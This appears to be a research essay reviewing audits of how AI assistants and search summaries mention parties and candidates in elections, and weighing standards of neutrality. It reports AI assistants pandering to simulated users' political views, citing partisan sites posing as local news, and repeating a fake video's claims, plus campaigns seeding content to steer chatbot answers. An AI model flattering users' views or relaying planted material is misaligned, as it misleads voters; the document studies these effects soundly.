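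One of these figures concerns a party in one product and the other a politician in another, so they don't show that AI mentions Reform eight times as often as Starmer. A text about British politics can mention Labour without naming its leader. Labour could have appeared in 90% of the same Overviews, and Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, in 10% of the same ChatGPT responses, in which case there would be almost no skew in either product.

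The two percentages also have different denominators, because the 88% excludes searches for which Google showed no Overview. Researchers at the Australian centre ADM+S found that nearly half of the political and news-related searches they examined produced an Overview. If the same were true of Peec AI's prompts, someone who typed them into Google would see Reform in a summary about 44% of the time. The ChatGPT figure needs no such adjustment, because ChatGPT replies to every prompt, even if only to refuse.

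A fair comparison would report how often Reform and Labour each appear in AI Overviews for the same prompts, and then do the same for ChatGPT. The number of data points is also a poor measure of precision, because there are 56 for each prompt and repeated answers to one prompt tend to be alike.

The other British study covers the local elections of May 2026. *How are AI chatbots helping voters choose who to vote for* (Barron, 2026) describes how the communications firm MHP Group put 100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between 21 and 27 April. The questions covered voters' concerns, from bin collections to crime. Labour appeared in 21% of the answers, the Greens in 15%, Reform in 14%, the Conservatives in 10% and the Liberal Democrats in 7%.

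Unlike the two Peec AI figures, these five can be compared with one another. They add up to 67%, so at least 33% of the answers named none of the five parties. Labour's lead might reflect a preference for Labour, or it might reflect that Labour was running the national government, which comes up in most questions about council funding or the police. Barron considers the prominence of the Greens and Reform more notable, since neither party had much of a record in local government to discuss.

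He gives no benchmark, however, and it isn't clear how many answers the firm analysed. He writes of 100 answers but counts 2,641 citations of the government's website in them, which would be 26 per answer for that site alone. The firm probably asked each question many times. He also says the questions were confined to the five largest parties. If this means that some questions named a party, the percentages partly reflect how the questions were worded. MHP Group also has a commercial interest in the subject, because the study advertises the firm's service for analysing AI answers.

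The studies differ in almost every respect that affects the result:

| Study | Systems | Date | Questions | Benchmark | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damião and colleagues, search engines | Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo | June and November 2024 | Short queries that named no party | Equal shares, news coverage, polls, last election | Radical right over-represented in Europe; Google emphasised issues more important to Republicans |
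| Damião and colleagues, assistants | ChatGPT, Copilot | June and November 2024, June 2025 | Four full questions per election | The same four | Greens over-represented; radical right above its 2019 share in ChatGPT |
| Geiß | AI chatbots | Norway's 2025 campaign | Conventional questions, and others with personal details | News sites and search engines | Similar issues and candidates; more even attention to major parties |
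| Peec AI | Google AI Overviews, ChatGPT | May 2026 | 5,000 prompts | None in the two figures above | Reform in 88% of Overviews; Starmer in 11% of ChatGPT responses |
| Barron | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | April 2026 | 100 on local election issues | None | Labour in 21% of answers, Greens 15%, Reform 14% |

The results for Reform and for Europe's radical right are not strong evidence of a single trend. The over-representation in 2024 was found mainly in search engines. Reform's 88% comes from summaries of search results, and no equivalent figure for Labour was published alongside it. Reform came third in the three assistants that MHP Group tested.

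### Other elections in 2025 and 2026

The Spanish audit of January 2026 counted mentions as well as recommendations. Gemini named about twice as many parties per answer as Perplexity or Copilot, so a party outside the top three was much more likely to appear in Gemini's answers. The prompts were direct requests for advice on which party to vote for, so the counts apply only to requests of that kind.

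The largest test for the 2026 US midterms is in Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*. Evertune, which helps brands become more visible in AI answers, ran 63,000 prompts in July through ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products. None of the six gave a name when asked "who should I vote for", and all declined to predict a winner. Assistants were less strict when the Spanish team repeated its audit before the November 2026 general election. Grok recommended a party in about 40% of its answers in that audit, but Evertune did not test Grok.

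Evertune says that it normally asks each question 100 times per model. If it did so here, the 63,000 prompts across six products covered only 105 different questions. Many of these asked where the Democratic and Republican parties stood on an issue, or where Jon Ossoff and Mike Collins stood in Georgia's Senate race. An assistant can hardly avoid names that are already in the question, so the test provides evidence about endorsement but almost none about visibility. It can't show whether the assistants would have brought up a third-party candidate.

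Evertune also estimates, from a collection of more than 150 million conversations, that users sent about 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats in August, compared with about 40,000 about the midterms. Elections were a similarly small part of the political conversations that Zu classified.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), tested four chatbots shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave them the views of different voters and compared their advice with that of two established online voting guides. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the radical-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80%. Parties such as the Christian democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB almost never came first, even for voters whose views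 matched theirs exactly.

The two groups that ChatGPT over-represented in 2024 were also radical-right and green parties. But the Dutch test counted first choices, which are endorsements rather than mentions. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had also won the most seats at the previous Dutch election, in 2023, so a chatbot that favoured large parties would have produced much the same result.

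## Why some names appear more often than others

The 2024 audit found that ChatGPT gave the Greens more than twice the share of mentions that polls would predict, but it couldn't show why. The training text may have contained a lot about green parties, or the developer's later training may have rewarded answers that list every group. Anyone who wants to correct a skew has to know its cause, because better web sources, for instance, won't help an assistant that answers without searching.

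Separating the causes means changing one of them and keeping the rest the same:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Some names are more common in the training text | With web search off, parties with similar votes but very different amounts of press coverage |
| Later training | The same model before and after that stage |
| Refusal rules | The same request in a wording that triggers a refusal and one that doesn't |
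| Web sources | The same question with search on and off, or with one website removed |
| The user's data | The same account with memory on and off |
| Campaigns' own efforts | Candidates picked at random to publish new material now, and others who wait |

Researchers have rarely made these comparisons with party names as the outcome. Most of the evidence concerns related outcomes, such as which websites an assistant cites or how slanted its answers are.

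### Names in the training text

*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that language models perform poorly on facts that rarely appear in text, which would put small parties at a disadvantage. This effect is hard to check directly because most developers keep their training text secret, so outsiders can't count the names in it.

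Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, took a less direct route. They measured how well models predict texts that the parties themselves produced. A language model gives a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it. An unlikely token costs more *bits*, where the number of bits is −log₂ of the probability. *Perplexity* turns the average cost over a text of *L* tokens into one number:

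perplexity = 2^(total bits / *L*)

If a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, encoding them takes 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The average is 2 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing each token from four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means the text was easier for the model to predict.

Lerner and Yvon tested ten models in five pairs. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. The texts came from party manifestos, debates in national parliaments and proceedings of the European Parliament, in 37 languages altogether. To compare party families across countries, they ranked five families in each of ten languages by how predictable their manifestos were. The most predictable family got 4 points and the least predictable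 got 0, so a model that treated them all alike would give each an average of 2.

| Party family | Average points, lowest to highest of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Nationalist and radical-right manifestos were the hardest for all ten models to predict. Conservative manifestos came second, and liberal ones were about as hard to predict as those of the left, so difficulty did not increase steadily from left to right.

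Results for individual parties don't always follow the averages. In Portugal, sentences from Chega's manifestos were harder for the largest base model to predict than those from the Socialists' (141 bits on average, compared with 117). In parliamentary speeches, though, Chega's sentences were about as hard to predict as those of Livre, a small green-left party. In the European Parliament, a Eurosceptic right-wing group was almost as predictable as the two largest groups, while the liberals and Greens were less predictable.

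None of this counts mentions. How well a model predicts what Chega's politicians wrote is a different matter from how readily it names Chega. A manifesto full of unusual phrases can be hard to predict even for a model that has seen the party's name a million times, because journalists, encyclopedias and political opponents all write about a party in words that are not its own. In the European part of the 2024 audit, ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than twice as often as the mainstream left, which is the reverse of what the manifesto rankings might lead one to expect. (ChatGPT was not among the ten models.)

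The political leaning of the training text is also a poor guide to who gets mentioned. Lerner and Yvon cite a 2025 study in which Ceron and colleagues ran a left–right classifier on English training data and found mostly left-leaning material. But a left-leaning article may name a right-wing party repeatedly to attack it.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving a base model the words "The parties standing in next month's election are" and recording the probability of each party's name. Some developers publish their training text, so researchers could compare those probabilities with how often each name appears in that text. They could then train copies of a small model on extra articles about one party and see whether that party's name comes up more. Only this last step would show that frequency causes mentions, because parties that people write about often also tend to be the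 ones a good answer would include.

### Later training and refusals

The perplexities of the base models and their instruction-trained versions correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 across the groups of the European Parliament. Lerner and Yvon conclude that unequal treatment of parties comes from the first stage of training and hardly changes in the later stage.

That conclusion is reasonable for predictability, but it doesn't apply to which names a model mentions. A developer could train a model to list every party on the ballot whenever someone asks who is standing, without making it any better at predicting Chega's manifesto. Lerner and Yvon call it trivial to train a model to give a particular answer to a particular question. To measure the effect on mentions, a researcher would have to compare the names the two versions produce. This is awkward with base models, because earlier researchers found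 that the models' answers to survey questions changed too much with the wording to be usable. Averaging over many openings would help.

Refusal rules can change the shares of mentions even if they treat every party identically. Suppose an assistant for the seven-party country gets 50 questions about who will win and 50 about who is standing. It would answer each question about who will win by naming the front-runners, Parties A and B, once each, and each question about who is standing by naming all seven parties once. If it answers everything, A and B each get 100 of the 450 mentions, or 22%, and the other five get 11% each. If the developer then forbids predictions, the assistant answers only the questions about who is standing, and every party gets 14%. A rule against discussing extremism could similarly cut mentions of a radical party.

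*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) is the best record of how such rules and updates affect election answers, and the source of the 16 million answers that Fortune reported on. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues wrote 573 questions, put each in 22 forms, and sent them to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some questions should have had the same answer whatever happened in the campaign. If the answers to those changed, the developer had probably changed the system.

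The answers changed, sometimes gradually and sometimes abruptly. Some shifts coincided with updates that developers had announced, and others had no known explanation. Most were mild but persisted across questions. A party's share of mentions could therefore rise overnight even though the party, the press and the voters had done nothing new, and an audit from a single week would miss the change.

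When Cen and colleagues asked models to compare candidates on traits such as competence and trustworthiness, GPT models refused most often, Claude models less often, and Gemini models least often. Refusal rules seem to apply to particular forms of question. Many models refused to predict the election winner but predicted how different groups of voters would answer exit polls. The researchers could use these predictions to calculate an implied winner, which was sometimes Kamala Harris and sometimes Donald Trump, depending on the poll question.

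These results concern refusals and opinions about candidates, and don't include a count of names. But Cen and colleagues published all the answers, so someone else could count the names. Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate during the period the answers cover. Only some of the models could search the web, so the others couldn't learn of the change from the news. Comparing how often the two groups mentioned Harris when the question named nobody would show how much of her visibility came from web pages and how much from training.

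### Which websites an assistant reads

When an assistant searches the web, its answer depends partly on which pages it fetches. Minici and colleagues asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week in May 2025 and compared the results with Google News. GPT-4o-mini returned almost as many links as Google News (1,657 versus 1,677) but from fewer than half as many websites (127 versus 291). Claude 3.7 Sonnet also drew on significantly fewer outlets per topic than Google News, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was not clearly different.

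The models also leaned in different directions. Compared with Google News, GPT-4o-mini gave more weight to right-leaning outlets and to outlets with a good factual record. Claude also leaned slightly right and included more institutional and civil-society sites, while Gemini leaned slightly left. So the assistants don't all share a single bias. However, the prompt was sent through an API and asked for ten articles in a fixed format, which is not how most people use these products.

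Commercial and legal arrangements also affect which outlets AI assistants use. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, put 100 news queries to four AI tools with personalisation off. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the BBC in none. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5% of theirs. IPPR points out that the Guardian has a licensing agreement with an AI company, whereas the BBC has tried to stop such companies from using its content. The licence may not be the whole explanation, because Gemini used the Guardian almost as often, at 53%.

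Outlets differ in which parties they cover, as the Austrian newspaper studies showed, so an assistant that relies on one newspaper could reproduce its choices. If Party D gets 15% of the mentions in the newspaper and 5% in a broadcaster's coverage, its share in an assistant's answers could be anywhere between the two, depending on how the assistant combines the two sources. A copyright contract could therefore affect which parties voters hear about.

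Partisan publishers have noticed the opportunity. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, studied 168 election answers from seven chatbots and published the results in Politico Magazine in September 2026. It found that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

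The prompts behind that 48.2% involved twelve particular sites, six on the left and six on the right, so the figure is not an estimate for election questions in general. The rates for individual chatbots range from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but with 24 answers each, the margin of error is up to 20 percentage points either way. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often during the period, so volume might explain the difference even if the models have no political bias. Comparing only sites that had published about equally often would test this. NewsGuard sells source labels for chatbots, which gives it a financial interest in the problem.

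A test by NPR comes closer to linking a source with a name. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a supposed local news site that had published 16 articles, all about McCann. Sites from the same network appeared in 19 answers about competitive House races, about half of those NPR collected. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites. Their influence therefore depends on the assistant as well as on what is available online.

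Even here, the effect on mentions is uncertain. McCann may have had the most detailed plan, in which case ChatGPT could have put him first without the Beacon. A developer could easily test this by removing the Beacon from the fetched pages and generating the answer again several times. An outsider could run a similar test by giving a model the text of the pages directly, with and without the Beacon.

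The Washington Post happened upon something like this experiment when it worked with a data firm to ask chatbots from six companies for a voter guide for an address in each of about 3,100 US counties. Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a tiny site that one man runs with AI agents, in 22% of its answers, and Copilot cited it in 75%. After the newspaper showed OpenAI the results, ChatGPT's figure fell to 4%. Meanwhile, Claude had moved from established non-profit guides to frequent links to the Ballot Brief.

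The fall to 4% may have had two causes. Ballotpedia, a long-established election site, had been blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings. It lifted the block at around the same time, so some of ChatGPT's answers may have switched back to Ballotpedia without any intervention by OpenAI. Either way, the mix of sources changed within weeks.

Errors on such a site can change who appears in an answer. The Ballot Brief merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and had sparse entries for some members of Congress. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a companion article on the same test, reports that Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Schaul and Duncan trace many of the errors they found to websites that also seemed to be AI-made. Nobody has counted how often these sites cause an assistant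 to add or drop a candidate.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports flaws in 90% of chatbots' answers about the midterms, but that figure combines factual errors, partisan lean and citations of state-controlled media, so it doesn't measure how much sources matter. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled media about as often as search engines linked to them. This suggests that assistants take some of their sources from ordinary search rankings.

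A citation also doesn't prove that the source shaped the answer. In October 2026, the design studio Convovo forced two models to pick a candidate in nearly 500 midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. Grok's searches often returned conservative sites, including a Christian voter guide in 39% of answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Those sites may have led Grok to the Republican, or Grok may have used search terms that a Republican would use. The test measured forced endorsements, and OpenAI objects that its developer interface does not reflect ChatGPT. Giving both models the same pages would show how much they still disagree.

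### What the assistant knows about the user

ChatGPT can draw on its memory of earlier conversations and on *custom instructions*, which are standing preferences the user types in. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) points out that both features retain opinions as well as facts. A farmer and a nurse could therefore hear about different parties after typing the same question. Geiß found something similar in Norway when users mentioned their job. Earlier in 2026, Columbia Journalism Review noted that no study had directly tested how such features change the news and news sources people see.

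The Princeton field audit provided the first good evidence from real accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project ran it between 31 October and 3 November 2026 in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, and compared the answers ChatGPT gave each of the 160 users with memory on and off. Participants first reported their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the administration, local election news and voting advice. One question was which Senate candidate a Texan worried mainly about living costs should support.

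The two AI judges were given all four answers a user got to a question together, in random order, without being told which had used memory. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side, a statistically significant shift at the 5% level.

This is a small shift. In this project, 0.12 standard deviations is roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, so 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points. Nearly every answer could have moved slightly, or about 3% of answers could have moved three points while the rest stayed the same. The second pattern would matter more to the people it affected. At least one answer did move three points. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one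 rated −3 with memory on, which recommended the Democratic candidate.

Only two of the 576 voting-advice answers were outright recommendations, and both were given with memory on. Memory was on for half of the answers, so both recommendations would fall in that half by chance a quarter of the time.

The researchers attribute the shift to emphasis largely because they ruled out sources and tone. A direct measure of emphasis would be more convincing. Algorithms+Elections Project data also show that memory changed the structure of answers, including their citations of government websites, so sourcing may have differed somewhat after all.

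The audit's main limitation for studying mentions is that it rated slant. An answer could become friendlier to Republicans by naming their candidate more often, describing the same candidate more favourably, or discussing inflation instead of abortion, and the score would be the same in all three cases. The project did record which candidate each answer named first, and comparing those names with memory on and off would test visibility directly. The judges saw four answers side by side, which may have made them more sensitive than a voter would be. ChatGPT often still has some personal details with memory off, so the comparison may understate the total effect. The Algorithms+Elections Project calls the analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change.

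Studies with simulated users find much larger effects. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play personas with various political views and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Although the personas never stated their ideology outright, the assistants moved towards the persona's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to personas with different ideologies. The effect was strongest for extreme personas.

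The Princeton audit found a slight shift and almost no difference in sources. One likely reason is that the personas talked about politics from the first message, whereas most people's chat histories contain little politics, judging by the conversations Zu classified. A persona played by a language model may also be more consistent and exaggerated than a real conservative or progressive. The 60–90% figure measures agreement, and an assistant can agree with a user about immigration without naming a party. The news sources it recommends are more relevant here, because a user who follows those recommendations will read about different politicians.

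Cen and colleagues tested a cruder form of personalisation by adding statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" to their questions. All the models they examined changed their answers to some degree, Gemini models most and GPT models least. Answers changed most on questions about the candidates, campaign events or the significance of the election. Questions about an election's significance also leave an assistant the most freedom to choose which issues to mention.

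Personal details don't affect everything, though. When Minici and colleagues told their models that the reader was rich or poor, young or old, or on the left or right, the models still differed from Google News in the same main ways.

### Candidates who write for chatbots

Campaigns now try to influence these answers. Their consultants call this *answer engine optimisation*, by analogy with search engine optimisation, which aims to make websites rank high in search results. The usual methods are to rewrite a candidate's website so that a program can easily find the candidate's positions, and to make sure that entries on reference sites are up to date. Well-funded campaigns might also publish material mainly for chatbots to pick up.

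The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes the best-known success story, that of Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Lloyd found that chatbots gave only basic information about him. When asked whom to support in the primary, a chatbot recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, and cited her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd added a page of questions and answers to his website, the chatbot favoured him.

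One change of answer is weak evidence, because chatbots vary their answers anyway. If this one recommended each candidate half the time, Lloyd had a one-in-four chance of getting Lakins in the first answer and himself in the second, even without changing his website. If he asked from his own account, the chatbot may also have remembered that he was the candidate. His story concerns a recommendation and the detail in an answer, so it is weak evidence about whether chatbots would name him more often to voters who had never heard of him.

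There is better evidence that new material can reach an answer quickly. caucusai, which sells research on this subject, published new content on Wikipedia and found it in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later. Three chatbots also repeated the slogan of Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska, when caucusai asked about her. But if the question already names Peltola, the slogan affects only what the answer says about her. One of caucusai's founders, quoted in The New York Times, said the company doesn't know why some messages appear in answers. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, thinks the models change too fast for anyone to control the process.

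People other than the candidates can use the same route, and they may do so to harm a candidate. In October 2026, a fake video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, and describes the video as linked to Russia. A count of mentions would record this as a gain in visibility for Talarico.

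A proper test of campaigns' efforts would need many candidates. Researchers could recruit little-known candidates in different races, randomly choose half to update their websites immediately, and ask the rest to wait a month. They would then use new accounts to ask several assistants questions that don't name anyone, and compare how often each group is mentioned. If updating raised a candidate's chance of being mentioned in an answer from 40% to 60%, researchers could detect the difference with about 95 candidates in each group and one answer per candidate. Firms that already track brands and politicians in AI answers, such as Peec AI, could collect the data cheaply.

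Such an experiment would measure the advantage of adding a page of questions and answers before an opponent does. Lakins can add one to her website too, and once both candidates have one, the chatbot may mention them about as often as it did before. It would then stop mentioning a candidate who lacked the time or money to keep up.

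## What neutrality in mentions could mean

If an AI assistant stops naming a candidate who can't afford to keep her website up to date, most people would call that unfair. It is harder to say how often the assistant should have named her. Damião and colleagues ask which of their four benchmarks an assistant should match, but they don't settle the question. There is a serious argument for each benchmark.

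### Seven standards

Under *equal mentions*, each of the *n* parties on the ballot gets a share of 1/*n*. The ballot paper also gives each party one line, and an assistant that copies it doesn't prejudge the result. The standard also needs no data that the assistant's own answers could have influenced. But a party gets the same share however few people support it. If one of seven parties splits into two that campaign for the same things, their combined share of mentions rises from 14.3% to 25% even if they gain no voters. Where registering a party is easy, an answer about the election could mostly name parties that hardly anyone intends to vote for.

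The *past votes* standard gives each party a share of mentions equal to its share of the vote at the last comparable election. It is the only standard based on what millions of people actually chose, and an official count is hard to manipulate. Its serious weakness is that a party founded since that election gets no mentions, while its rivals get attention that could help them win votes again. Using seats instead of votes makes the benchmark depend on the electoral system as well. In the British general election of 2024, Reform UK won 14.3% of the vote and 5 of the 650 seats, while the Liberal Democrats won 12.2% of the vote and 72 seats. Reform should therefore get slightly more mentions than the Liberal Democrats if the benchmark uses votes, but only about a fourteenth as many if it uses seats.

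*Current polls* reflect the choice that voters face now, including new parties, but they measure small parties badly. In a poll of 1,000 people, a party on 3% has a margin of error of about one point either way, so its proper share of mentions could be anywhere from 2% to 4%. Many polls group such parties as "others", and town council elections often have no polls. Pollsters also choose which parties to offer as answers, so the benchmark partly depends on their decisions about whom to mention.

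If *news coverage* is the standard, an assistant should mention each party in proportion to its share of press mentions. Journalists follow politics full time, and their coverage reflects a resignation or a new manifesto long before election results do. An assistant that matches the news adds no skew of its own, but it inherits any skew in the news, such as the extra attention to the radical right in most countries in the 2024 European audit. The standard also depends on which outlets are counted, since tabloids and public broadcasters cover different parties.

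*Public demand* is a party's share of all searches or questions about parties. The argument for using it is that assistants exist to tell people what they want to know. But people can't ask about a party they have never heard of, and a voter who asks who is standing does so because they don't know the names. Public demand also counts every search equally, whether it is about a leader's divorce or a tax plan.

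Under *relevance to the question*, the assistant names a party if leaving it out would make the answer materially less accurate or complete. This is what a good teacher would do, and it lets the right names change with the question. A user who asks who could form the next government needs two or three names, and one who asks who would abolish tuition fees needs the names of whichever parties would. But relevance has no numerical measure, so a developer can defend almost any omission afterwards as a judgment of relevance, even if the real cause was that few people had written about the party. Auditors can limit this by writing down their criteria before they see any answers. They can also ask coders who support different parties which names each question requires, though the standard doesn't settle cases where those coders disagree.

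*Like treatment of like cases* means that two parties that are the same in the relevant respects should get the same attention on average. Formally, if *xᵢ* = *xⱼ*, then E(*sᵢ*) = E(*sⱼ*), where *s* is a party's share of mentions and *x* lists features such as its support, its number of candidates and whether it has published a plan on the subject. People who disagree about every benchmark can still agree that if two parties have 8% support and equally detailed plans, one shouldn't get ten times as many mentions as the other. But the standard sets no requirement for parties that differ, so an assistant that names every party above 15% and none below it meets the standard. People can also dispute which features to include, because adding "has seats in parliament" makes a new party different from all its established rivals, and the standard then no longer requires equal attention for them.

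Researchers could also ask partisans to judge neutrality. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called *maximum equal approval*. On a controversial topic, the same percentage of people on each side should say that the assistant's answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. If one answer satisfies 80% of Party A's supporters and 40% of Party D's, and another satisfies 60% of both, the second is better. The paper is concerned with perspectives, but researchers could ask supporters of all seven parties about names in the same way. However, low approval in one group would lower the target for all the others. Party G's supporters, with 3% of the vote, could lower it as much as Party A's could, and would have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction.

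### Four hard cases

The invented figures below show the share of mentions each standard would give in four awkward cases. The new party is one of eight on its ballot, the tiny party and the party in a scandal each compete with six others, and the four independents face two major-party candidates.

| Standard | New party, founded since the last election | Tiny party, the only one that would abolish the army | Four independents together | Party whose treasurer has just been arrested |
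|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mentions | 12.5% | 14.3% | 66.7% | 14.3% |
| Past votes | 0% | 3% | 0% | 10% |
| Current polls | 18% | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| News coverage | 25% | 1% | 2% | 40% |
| Public demand | 30% | 1% | 3% | 45% |
| Relevance | High if the user asks who could win | High if the user asks about defence | All four if the user asks who is standing | High on corruption, low on housing |
| Like treatment | Same as other parties with its support | Same as other tiny parties with a unique policy | Same for each independent | Same as a rival after a similar arrest |

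Allocating mentions by past votes works badly for the new party, because a user who asked what the election was about would not hear of its most surprising contestant. Allocating them by coverage or demand gives the party too many, since novelty brings a party more attention than support. If the party fades before polling day, it will have had months of extra visibility just for being new. Polls work best here, although an average of recent polls will lag behind a party that is gaining support every week.

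All five numerical benchmarks are flawed for the party that would abolish the army because they set one share for every question. A user who asks who would abolish the army needs only this party's name, while a user who asks about hospital waiting lists may not need it at all. It would be absurd to apply a benchmark of 3% to each topic, though it could still be reasonable for the assistant's answers as a whole.

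In the race with independents, mentioning all six candidates equally would give two-thirds of the mentions to four people with 6% of the support between them. Yet States United had good reason to complain that assistants name only the Republican and the Democrat. Naming only those two is wrong if a user asks who is standing, but it is enough if the user asks who is likely to win, as long as the answer adds that others are standing.

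If neutrality means matching news coverage, an assistant is neutral when it gives the party with the arrested treasurer 40% of mentions, even in answers about housing. Most of those mentions would damage the party, so it would prefer to get less than its share. An auditor would learn more by checking whether the assistant treats similar scandals alike. Real scandals are rarely similar enough to compare, but the auditor could write a fictitious news page about an arrest, copy it with another party's name, and give each version to the assistant before asking about the election. If the assistant mentions one party's arrest in half of its answers and the other's in a tenth, it is treating the parties differently.

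### Why no pattern can satisfy every standard

Equal mentions give each of the *n* parties a 1/*n* share of mentions, while vote-proportional mentions give party *i* a share equal to its vote share, *vᵢ*. A pattern of mentions can match both only if every party won the same number of votes (*vᵢ* = 1/*n*).

In the seven-party country from the start, where vote shares run from 34% down to 3%, equal shares and vote shares are 33.4 points apart in total variation distance. By the triangle inequality, an assistant's distances from these two benchmarks must add up to at least 33.4 points. The assistant will therefore be at least 16.7 points away from one of them, so a critic who is free to choose the benchmark can always find a skew.

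A developer could mix the two:

*bᵢ* = *λvᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)/*n*

With *λ* = 0.5, Party A's share is 24% and Party G's is 9%. This is a reasonable compromise, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.8. The choice depends on how much help small parties ought to get, which parties disagree about.

According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls found a similar conflict among three kinds of neutrality, which he argued can't all hold at once. Applied to mentions, *procedural neutrality* would mean using the same rule for every party, *neutrality of aim* would mean not trying to help any of them, and *neutrality of effect* would mean leaving their support unchanged. Rawls thought that the last was impossible. The radio advertisements that J-PAL describes show that the first two can hold without it, since they treated all candidates for mayor alike and still reduced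 votes for incumbents. Having no effect is also unattractive as an ideal because, as Stray points out, a machine trained to leave people's beliefs unchanged would lie to stop them from changing their minds.

### When mentions change the benchmark

The assistant may also help produce the news coverage and public demand it is measured against. Damião and colleagues raise this problem about search engines, where a party's high ranking may reflect public demand or may have caused it. An auditor who uses demand as the benchmark could then treat a skew as justified by demand that the skew helped create.

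Suppose that, if assistants did not exist, 10% of the questions people asked about parties would concern Party D. An assistant always gives Party D a share of mentions 4 points above its current share of questions, and each point of mentions above 10% adds half a point to its share of questions the following month. The assistant starts by giving Party D 14% of mentions, which raises its share of questions to 12%. It then gives the party 16% of mentions, which raises its share of questions to 13%. The two figures eventually settle at 18% of mentions and 14% of questions. An auditor who compares them will report a skew of 4 points, but Party D is getting 8 points more than it would if the assistant followed people's independent interest.

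More generally, let *b* be demand without the assistant, *m* the party's share of mentions, *d* the demand that the auditor observes, and *α* the fraction of the excess that carries over. Then *d* = *b* + *α*(*m* − *b*), so

*m* − *d* = (1 − *α*)(*m* − *b*)

The left side is the skew the auditor measures, and *m* − *b* is the skew relative to independent interest. When *α* is 0.5, the auditor measures half of that skew. As *α* approaches 1, the assistant looks neutral however skewed its mentions are. At present *α* is probably small, because few people consult assistants about elections. If *α* were 0.05, the benchmark would hide only a twentieth of the skew.

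Feedback can also turn luck into a lasting advantage. Suppose two new parties are equally popular and each has one article about it. Writers follow existing coverage, choosing the subject of each new article at random in proportion to the number of articles each party already has. Mathematicians call this process *Pólya's urn*. In the long run, a party's share of the coverage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so there is a one in five chance that one of the parties gets more than 90%. An assistant that matched this coverage would seem faithful to the press, even though the imbalance came only from which party the first few articles happened to cover.

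Mentions may win a party support, and so affect its votes and polls. But an election result is fixed for several years, so an assistant can't change that benchmark from one month to the next. For coverage and demand, the best protection against the assistant's influence is to use figures from before it became popular, or to measure demand among people who don't use an assistant, though neither works for a new party.

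### Each answer, each user or all answers

The standards also need to specify whether they apply to each answer or to the total over many answers. Suppose one assistant in the seven-party country names a single party in each answer, picked at random with probability equal to its vote share. Over a million answers, its mentions match the vote shares almost exactly, but each answer leaves out six parties and is on average 77 points away from the vote shares. Another assistant always names Parties A, B and C once each. Each of its answers is 26.7 points away from the vote shares, and so is the total. The second assistant is better for someone who asks only once, but worse for Party D, which won 10% of the vote and is never mentioned.

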